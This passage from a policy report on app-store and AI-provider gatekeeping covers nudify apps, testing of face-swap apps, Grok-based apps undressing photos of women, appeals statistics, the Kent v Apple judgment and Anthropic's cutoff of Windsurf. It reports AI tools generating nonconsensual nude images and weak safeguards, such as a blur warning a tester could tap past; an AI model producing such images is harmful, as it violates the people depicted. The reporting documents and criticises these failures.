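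Some nudify apps are hard to detect, which is another possible explanation. The apps in the network that WIRED found, for example, showed reviewers something harmless. Apps that turn up in a search for "nudify" are much easier to detect. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swapping apps in the two stores and tested 155 of them by hand. Indicator reports that 109 of those could make fake nudes and another 16 refused only some attempts. At an assumed 15 minutes per app, one person could test all 420 in under three weeks.

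The remaining 30 apps in the study apparently refused every attempt, so developers can build face-swapping apps with working safeguards. Some of the others needed only small changes. AI Dress Up detected a nude picture, blurred it and warned of adult content, but then let the tester tap to see it. Its developer, Bizo Mobile, tightened the safeguards in the Android version soon after hearing about the test.

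Vague rules explain some of the disagreement. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, who says he kept Apple's guidelines "gray on purpose" so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. For pornography, reviewers were essentially expected to know it when they saw it. Google's policy is more specific and bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank. Yet Google had slightly more of these apps than Apple, so a clearer rule evidently wasn't enough to keep them out.

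The wording matters more for bikinis. The Tech Transparency Project says an app that puts a real woman in a bikini breaches Google's policy on objectifying people. The makers of the companion app Kindroid replied that swimwear isn't sexual content. Reface's developer said Google had investigated the face-swapping app after the January report and found it fully compliant. If Google agrees with these developers, some of the counted apps didn't break its rules as it interprets them.

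Finally, the stores may be reluctant to remove large companies' apps. In October 2025, under pressure from the Justice Department, Apple removed ICEBlock, a small developer's app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, but X and Grok stayed in its store. Treating X differently is defensible, because removing it would cut off millions of people who had never asked Grok to undress anyone. The stores also give many small developers a chance to fix their apps. But X, unlike a small developer, had reason to doubt that Apple or Google would carry out a threat of removal.

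No single explanation covers all of this, but it seems more likely that the companies gave the problem low priority than that they were unable to act or deliberately planned to profit. Both removed dozens of apps soon after receiving a list from a small watchdog group, which had made it by searching for apps and testing them with photos. The companies could have done the same themselves, and Google's suspension of hundreds of apps suggests that it eventually started to.

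### What outside pressure achieved

Reports from researchers and journalists got the fastest results, usually within days, but a store tends to remove only the apps listed in a report and wait for the next list. Blocking search terms was a more general fix, though people could get around it by searching for "AI photo editor".

Payment companies have less influence here than they had over Civitai, because Apple and Google process the payments for apps in their stores. The store itself is therefore usually the payment company that matters for a phone app. A card company sees a nudify app purchase as a purchase from Apple, so it would have to threaten the whole App Store, which is hard to imagine. In August 2025, 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to leading technology and financial companies about deepfakes, according to Sherman.

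Advertising is another point of control. Ads on Meta's platforms brought customers to some of the disguised apps, so stopping those ads would have reduced the apps' business. In September, Chiu (2026) wrote to Meta about such ads and the company's duty to report apparent child exploitation.

Liability could change the stores' incentives more lastingly. American law generally protects online services from lawsuits over material that other people publish, which may be why San Francisco emphasized payments as well as hosting in its letters. The threatened penalty was at least $25,000 per violation. The total would start at $325,000, a negligible sum for either company, if each of the 13 apps counted as one violation, but it could be enormous if each sale or each image counted.

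The city has had some success with this approach against smaller targets. It sued 16 nudify websites in 2024. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), ten were offline by June 2025, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. But suing websites one at a time is slow, and one change in Apple's or Google's review would affect many more apps. In December 2026, Sherman's organization, UltraViolet Action, was still urging attorneys general to take legal action against the app stores.

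### Laws that make stores check apps

Several governments have given app stores duties of their own, but most of these rules address other problems:

| Rules | What they ask of stores | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and act on notices of illegal content | Strictest duties binding on Apple's and Google's stores since August 2023 |
| UK code of practice for app stores | Vet apps for security and privacy | Voluntary since its publication in December 2022 |
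| US state laws on age checks | Establish users' ages and get a parent's consent for minors | Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025, and a federal judge blocked the Texas law that December |
| China's rules on labelling AI content | Ask at listing whether an app generates content with AI, and check its labelling documents | Binding since September 2025 |

The EU's law fits nudify apps best. It requires the largest platforms to assess risks that include gender-based violence, and it applies to search and advertising systems as well as listings. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, a far larger threat than San Francisco's. A store could still satisfy the law on paper by writing a thorough risk assessment while enforcing its own rules weakly, so the law's effect depends largely on whether the Commission tests the apps itself.

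The British code would do little to stop nudify apps, because a nudify app can still protect its customers' data. Age checks would help keep teenagers from using these apps only if the apps had accurate ratings. Both stores base ratings on what developers report about their own apps, and 31 of the nudify apps found in April were rated as suitable for minors. A parent asked to approve a photo editor rated for nine-year-olds has little reason to refuse. Age checks also don't protect victims when the user is an adult.

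China's approach has the advantage of applying before publication, when a store can use what it learns about which apps generate images to decide which ones to test. But the rule concerns the labelling of AI content, and a label doesn't prevent an app from making fake nudes. The rule also doesn't govern what Chinese developers sell through Apple's and Google's stores in other countries, where the Tech Transparency Project found several of these developers.

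The main American law on these images, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. The law gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. This process helps victims once someone posts a picture, but the law doesn't require a store to remove the app that made it. AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026) reported that lawmakers warned Apple and other companies in November to crack down on nudify apps or face action by Congress.

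### Pressure on model providers and AI marketplaces

Regulators already act against a model provider when it runs the product people use. On January 16, California's attorney general sent Grok's maker, xAI, a cease-and-desist letter (Varona, 2026, *Calif. AG Orders xAI To Stop Enabling Sexualized Deepfakes*). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualized images made with Grok.

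A provider attracts much less attention when its model is inside someone else's app. In April, testers tried an iPhone app called Uncensored AI, which displayed a notice that xAI might process their images and then edited an image to make a woman topless. The developer, Masaki Matsushita, said he hadn't known that xAI's model, Grok, could produce such extreme content, and he tightened the app's moderation settings. xAI didn't respond to the group's questions. Without the notice, the testers might not have known whose model the app used. Apple requires apps to disclose when they send personal data to an AI company, which could help outsiders trace this kind of misuse to a provider.

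The provider was also in the best position to stop it. Apple can remove one app at a time, but a provider that refuses to undress people in photographs blocks the practice in every app that uses its model. It could build that refusal into the service so that developers can't turn it off. Some providers also offer separate moderation tools. Collart, an app that had undressed a test figure of a woman in January, refused a similar request in March, though it would still put her in a bikini. Its developer said it was adding OpenAI's moderation tool.

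AI marketplaces face more uneven pressure. Researchers can test public skills and models much as they tested phone apps, and their reports have led ClawHub and Hugging Face to remove some. Payment companies can pressure only the sites that take card payments. Laws written for phone app stores may not cover directories of agent add-ons, and most of these directories are probably too small for the EU's strictest rules.

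Some agent platforms will also have the same conflict of interest as app stores. Meta plans to take a fee when its agent Muse helps a business complete a sale, so it will earn money from some of the businesses it has to police. Meta could reduce the conflict by letting outside researchers test what Muse recommends and by publishing how much it earns from businesses it later removes. Apple and Google have not published this figure for nudify apps.

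## Errors, abuse of power and limits on gatekeepers

A gatekeeper that can remove nudify apps can also remove an honest developer's app by mistake, at a government's request or to protect its own income. In most countries, a developer Apple rejects has no other practical way to get an app onto iPhones.

### How often Apple reverses its decisions

Developers can appeal when Apple removes an app or closes an account. The figures for 2025 come from Apple:

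| | App removals | Account closures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | 166,899 | 193,035 |
| Appeals | 26,305 | 10,127 |
| Apps or accounts restored | 423 | 499 |
| Restored, as a share of appeals | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Restored, as a share of decisions | 0.25% | 0.26% |

Apple says it rejects most of the appeals because most of them concern fraud or, for apps, fraud and illegality. This is plausible, since a fraudster loses nothing by appealing.

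But a weak appeals process could produce the same numbers. If Apple was wrong in 1.6% of the removals that developers appealed, and its staff caught every mistake, it would restore about 420 apps. It would restore the same number if it was wrong in 10% of cases and its staff caught only 16% of the mistakes, but about 2,200 developers would then have wrongly lost both their app and their appeal.

These rates exclude developers who never appealed. About 84% of removals led to no appeal, although some of the appeals counted may concern removals from earlier years. Many of the apps without appeals were outdated and their developers had probably lost interest, but other developers may not have appealed because they expected to lose.

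Some developers can also complain under an EU regulation on online platforms. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, of which five succeeded. Over five years, 22 of 211 succeeded, or about 10%. This route may be fairer, or the few developers who use it may have stronger cases. A successful complaint doesn't always mean Apple was wrong. In three of the five recent cases, the developer supplied information to address a violation. In the other two, Apple investigated and found evidence in the developer's favour.

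An outsider could test the appeals process by re-examining a random sample of 400 rejected appeals. The sample should contain no wrongly removed apps if Apple's staff catch every mistake, and about 34 in the less favorable scenario.

### Removals that governments demand

Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 because governments demanded it. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them (59%), Vietnam for 335 and mainland China for 196.

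The total doesn't separate censorship from ordinary law enforcement. An illegal casino and a tool for reading banned newspapers would each count as one app. A separate Apple data file lists the law each government cited, which helps, but a vague law can cover almost anything.

All 39 removals in the United States involved apps by TikTok's owner that a federal law barred from the store. Apple restored them on February 13, 2025, following an executive order. Congress hadn't changed the law, so access to an app used by millions of people depended on one president's decision.

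Those 39 apps make up the whole American count, so it can't include ICEBlock, which Apple removed in October 2025 under pressure from the Justice Department. The figures therefore miss some political removals. Informal pressure is arguably worse than a formal demand because it gives the developer no order to challenge in court.

A government could put similar pressure on a model provider, for example by telling it to stop its model from discussing a protest. This would at once affect every tutoring site and news assistant built on the model. People may also be less likely to notice an omission from an answer than the disappearance of an app.

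### Apple's security argument in court

Apple has traditionally allowed iPhone apps only from its own store and made developers use its payment system for digital purchases, usually with a 30% commission. It defends both restrictions as protection for users. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), a British judgment in a claim on behalf of about 36 million people, examines this defence in detail.

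Apple argued that other stores would care less about safety, have less data to train their screening tools and know less about iOS. Its head of software, Craig Federighi, gave the example of an attacker who builds a web page that looks like the App Store to offer a fake banking app.

Kent's lawyers replied that Apple could keep checking every developer and every app even if people got the apps from other stores. Federighi accepted that this was possible in principle and thought Apple would do it.

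The tribunal accepted that Apple's control makes the iPhone somewhat safer but rejected the defence. People who value Apple's protection could keep using only Apple's store, so a total ban on other stores was neither necessary nor proportionate. The tribunal also noted that Apple had almost no internal documents linking the restrictions to their claimed benefits. If safety had been the main reason for the restrictions, Apple's staff would presumably have written about it.

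According to a summary by the Competition Appeal Tribunal's registry, damages depend on how far Apple's commission exceeded 17.5% for distributing apps and 10% for handling payments. The tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal, as Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected Apple appeal of ruling Kent v Apple* records.

The tribunal accepted that if the iPhone were opened to other app stores, some people might use a bad one, perhaps without understanding the risk, and lose money. But it held that the law doesn't allow a dominant company to protect users from such harm at the expense of competition. Someone who cares only about how many people are defrauded could accept all the tribunal's findings of fact and still prefer Apple's restrictions.

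An Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. He held that conduct with a security purpose can also have a substantial anti-competitive purpose, according to AppleInsider's *Epic Games gains partial victory over Apple and Google in Australia*. He also found that important parts of the iPhone's security can work regardless of where an app comes from (MLex's *Judgment released in Epic Games' Australian antitrust case against Apple* (2025)). Apple disagrees with many of his findings, denies having a monopoly in any market, and says the App Store is safe and secure for users.

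The American dispute is more plainly about money. Lower courts found that Apple had wilfully defied a 2021 order on App Store fees, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review that finding (Constantin, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, 2026). Apple had charged commission when developers sent customers to cheaper payment methods outside the store. Apple argues that a court shouldn't punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). The Supreme Court will hear the case on January 11, 2027 (Indie Tooling, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*, 2026).

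### Alternative stores and notarization

The EU forced Apple to allow other app stores in 2024, and Japan has since adopted similar rules, according to Information Age's *Apple ordered to allow third-party app stores in Australia* (2026). Apple can still charge developers in the EU. Lovejoy's *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (2026) reports that the EU has welcomed Apple's latest terms, which set fees of 5% to 26%, depending on a developer's turnover and sales channels.

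In October 2026, Beach ordered Apple to go further in Australia. From March 1, 2027, it must let people install apps from other stores and from websites. Tsai (2026), in *Australia*, quotes reports that Apple is not allowed to charge for this access or audit developers' outside sales. Apple plans to appeal and can ask to delay the change until May 3 (Mendes (2026), in *Apple must open iPhone to alternative app stores in Australia*).

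Apple keeps some control over apps from outside the App Store through notarization, a lighter check that an app must pass before an iPhone will install it. Notarization focuses on issues such as malware and privacy and leaves out most of the App Store's rules on business and content. Beach allowed Apple to keep notarization in Australia, provided the automated scan has a genuine security or privacy purpose. He also allowed "a suitably qualified third party" to notarize apps in Apple's place.

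This keeps much of the protection against malicious code while making it harder for Apple to block an app because it threatens Apple's income. But a nudify app could well pass, so each store would have to keep such apps out itself.

Being allowed to open a rival store also doesn't guarantee customers. Llanes and Madio (2025), in *App Store Competition*, use a preliminary economic model to show how a pre-installed store could survive against a cheaper one:

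1. A developer earns money from subscriptions, of which the store takes a share, and from advertising, of which it takes nothing.
2. If the store takes a larger share, subscriptions become less valuable relative to advertising. The developer lowers the price to attract more users.
3. In a rival store that takes a smaller share, the developer would therefore like to charge more. But people would then buy from the pre-installed store.
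4. The developer sets the same price in both stores, so people have no reason to install the second.

Suppose the maximum price each person would pay for an app subscription is spread evenly between $0 and $10, and each subscriber also brings the developer $2 in advertising revenue. The developer's most profitable price is $3.57 if the store takes 30% of the subscription price, and $3.89 if it takes 10%.

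The result can change for apps that cost money to run, which Llanes and Madio say is increasingly common with AI. If each subscriber also uses $3 of computing, the best price becomes $5.56 in the store with the lower commission and $5.71 in the other. These amounts are invented. The model also suggests that letting developers sell outside the store is more likely to reduce commissions than competition between stores is.

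### Whether opening the iPhone has increased malware

Much of Apple's evidence in the Kent case came from Android. For example, Apple cited the security company RiskIQ's count of blacklisted apps in Google Play, which was 25,647 in 2019 and 10,292 in 2020. Google Play is Android's official store, so the count is weak evidence about the danger of allowing other stores. The count also fell by 60% in a year while Android still allowed other stores.

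Apple also cited the study by Kotzias and colleagues, who found a higher rate of unwanted software in alternative Android markets but wide variation among them. Android differs from iOS in other ways. Google didn't require all developers to verify their identities until 2023, and many companies make Android phones, which can delay security fixes. The tribunal couldn't tell how much of the difference in safety came from Apple's control of distribution.

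A better test would compare iPhones in the EU before and after 2024 with iPhones in countries where Apple still allows only its own store. Apple argued that the EU's law was too recent to show the full effects of weaker security, according to *Apple Disputes Australian Court Finding of iOS App Store Monopoly* (2025). That argument weakens each year the law is in force. Heer claims in *Australia Becomes Latest Region to Require More Competitive iOS App Distribution* (2026) that other regions have opened up "essentially without issue", but offers no measurements.

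The tribunal thought experience in the EU, the Netherlands and South Korea suggested that competition was workable. But it was judging the effect on Apple's services and did not count how many phones were infected.

A low number of infections would be little evidence of safety if hardly anyone used the new stores. As on Android, the most useful measure would be the risk per install from each source. Apple notarizes outside apps and can disable them, so it could publish how many it has disabled from each store, along with the number of installs.

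### Apple's commitments in the UK

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has focused on how Apple treats developers inside its store. In Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), which took effect on April 1, the company promises to:

- keep its review team independent of the teams that make Apple's own apps
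- explain every rejection and let developers appeal it, or challenge the guideline itself
- restrict and log its staff's access to the data that developers submit for review, so that Apple doesn't use it to compete with them
- publish annual figures for UK developers, including how many appealed a rejection and how many won.

Apple also says it will aim to decide 90% of submissions within 24 hours. In July, a developer quoted an Apple email that put the figure at 50%, so the target is demanding.

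The new figures will fill a gap, since Apple's transparency report covers appeals against removals but not rejections. The first set, due by the end of March 2027, will include the share of appeals that Apple decides within 60 days, a long wait for a small company that can't sell its only app.

The main weakness is that Apple still judges its own decisions. Appeals go to Apple's App Review Board, and the review team is independent only of other teams within the company. The CMA will receive confidential reports, which may reveal a pattern of unfair treatment, but the commitments don't give developers an outside body to appeal to.

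### Windsurf loses access to Claude

AI model providers also compete with the developers who depend on them. For instance, Anthropic sells access to Claude to companies that make coding tools, and it sells its own coding tool, Claude Code.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude it sold to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. American Bazaar quotes him as saying Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

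Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025)). He also cited limited computing capacity. Neither reason was about safety. Neither OpenAI nor Windsurf had confirmed the purchase at the time (Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025)), and it later fell through.

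Anthropic's reasons are understandable. Few companies would want to supply their largest rival. Each request to Claude also uses scarce chips, whereas listing one more app costs Apple very little. But Windsurf's customers had done nothing wrong, and some of them faced disruption because of a deal that never happened.

Windsurf had more alternatives than a developer banned by Apple. It could still get some access to Claude through other suppliers and could use other companies' models. The harm from losing access to a model therefore depends on how much better that model is than the rest and how long a product takes to adapt to a different one.

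Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, see the case as an abuse of power by a dominant supplier. They cite an estimate that developers paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before. They propose banning providers from unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality, from cutting off customers for competing with them, and from using customers' data to copy those customers' products.

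Such a ban would have protected Windsurf. But it could require a provider to keep serving a rival it suspects of training a competing model on the provider's answers. Fraudsters might also claim discrimination when a provider cuts them off, delaying the cutoff while they keep operating. The law would therefore need a safety exception, which providers would have a reason to apply too broadly.

### A few large providers or many small marketplaces

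More competition among gatekeepers would limit the damage that any one of them could do by abusing its power. It would also make some safety problems harder to manage:

| | A few large model providers | Many small add-on marketplaces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | One refusal can cover every product that uses the model | A developer can take a rejected add-on elsewhere |
| Shared warnings | One company can spot the same attack against many customers | Each marketplace sees only part of an attack |
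| Censorship | A government needs to pressure only a few companies | Banned material is more likely to survive, including harmful material |
| Single points of failure | One mistake can stop thousands of products | A mistake has less reach, but may go unnoticed for longer |

Small marketplaces could warn one another by sharing a list of the hashes of malicious add-ons. But if every marketplace automatically blocked everything on the list, the list's maintainers would become a new central gatekeeper, and a mistaken entry would remove an honest developer's add-on from every marketplace.

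Treating entries differently according to the evidence would be safer. Marketplaces could automatically block an add-on if two organizations had independently confirmed that it was stealing passwords, and send less certain cases to their own reviewers. Each entry should include the evidence and a way to appeal. The list should exclude disputes about politics or taste, so that one marketplace's ban doesn't spread to all the others.

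### Separating safety checks from commercial terms

Independent reviewers or common standards could stop gatekeepers from using safety as an excuse for protecting their income. Payments already work partly this way, because payment companies have to meet an industry-wide security standard. The tribunal pointed to that standard when Apple argued that outside payment companies might put iPhone users at risk. It acknowledged that breaches still happen, but didn't think this justified giving Apple a monopoly.

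A common standard for agent add-ons could require signed manifests and activity records, which any qualified reviewer could check. A standard for judging whether an add-on's instructions are safe would be harder to write.

Disputes can also take too long to settle. Kent's security expert, Wenke Lee, suggested an industry body to settle those between Apple and other stores, but conceded that it could take months. A password stealer can do its damage in minutes. The gatekeeper should therefore be able to block a suspected attack immediately. An independent reviewer should then examine the decision, and could order the gatekeeper to restore the add-on if the block was a mistake.

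Commercial decisions don't need the same urgency. If Anthropic had been required to give Windsurf 90 days' notice, it could still have stopped supplying a future rival, and Windsurf would have had time to find other capacity. A provider that wanted to skip the notice period would have to show a reviewer evidence of harm.

Some rules protect both users and the company's own business. Apple's ban on apps that run unreviewed code protects users, but it also discourages software that could bypass the App Store and its commission. The Kent judgment suggests tests for such rules. A reviewer could ask whether a narrower rule would protect users nearly as well, whether the company's staff recorded a safety reason when they made the rule, and whether the company follows the rule in its own products.

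Reviewers would also need protection from commercial pressure. If developers chose and paid them, the most lenient reviewers would get the most work. If the gatekeeper chose them, they might hesitate to overrule it. A regulator could instead assign cases at random and pay for the work with a levy on large gatekeepers. Model providers would also have to let reviewers see some customers' requests, so there would need to be strict limits on what reviewers could read and keep.

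Appeals reveal only decisions that were too strict, because nobody appeals when a gatekeeper approves a harmful app that makes money. Independent reviewers should therefore also test a random sample of approved products, including some of the gatekeeper's best sellers.
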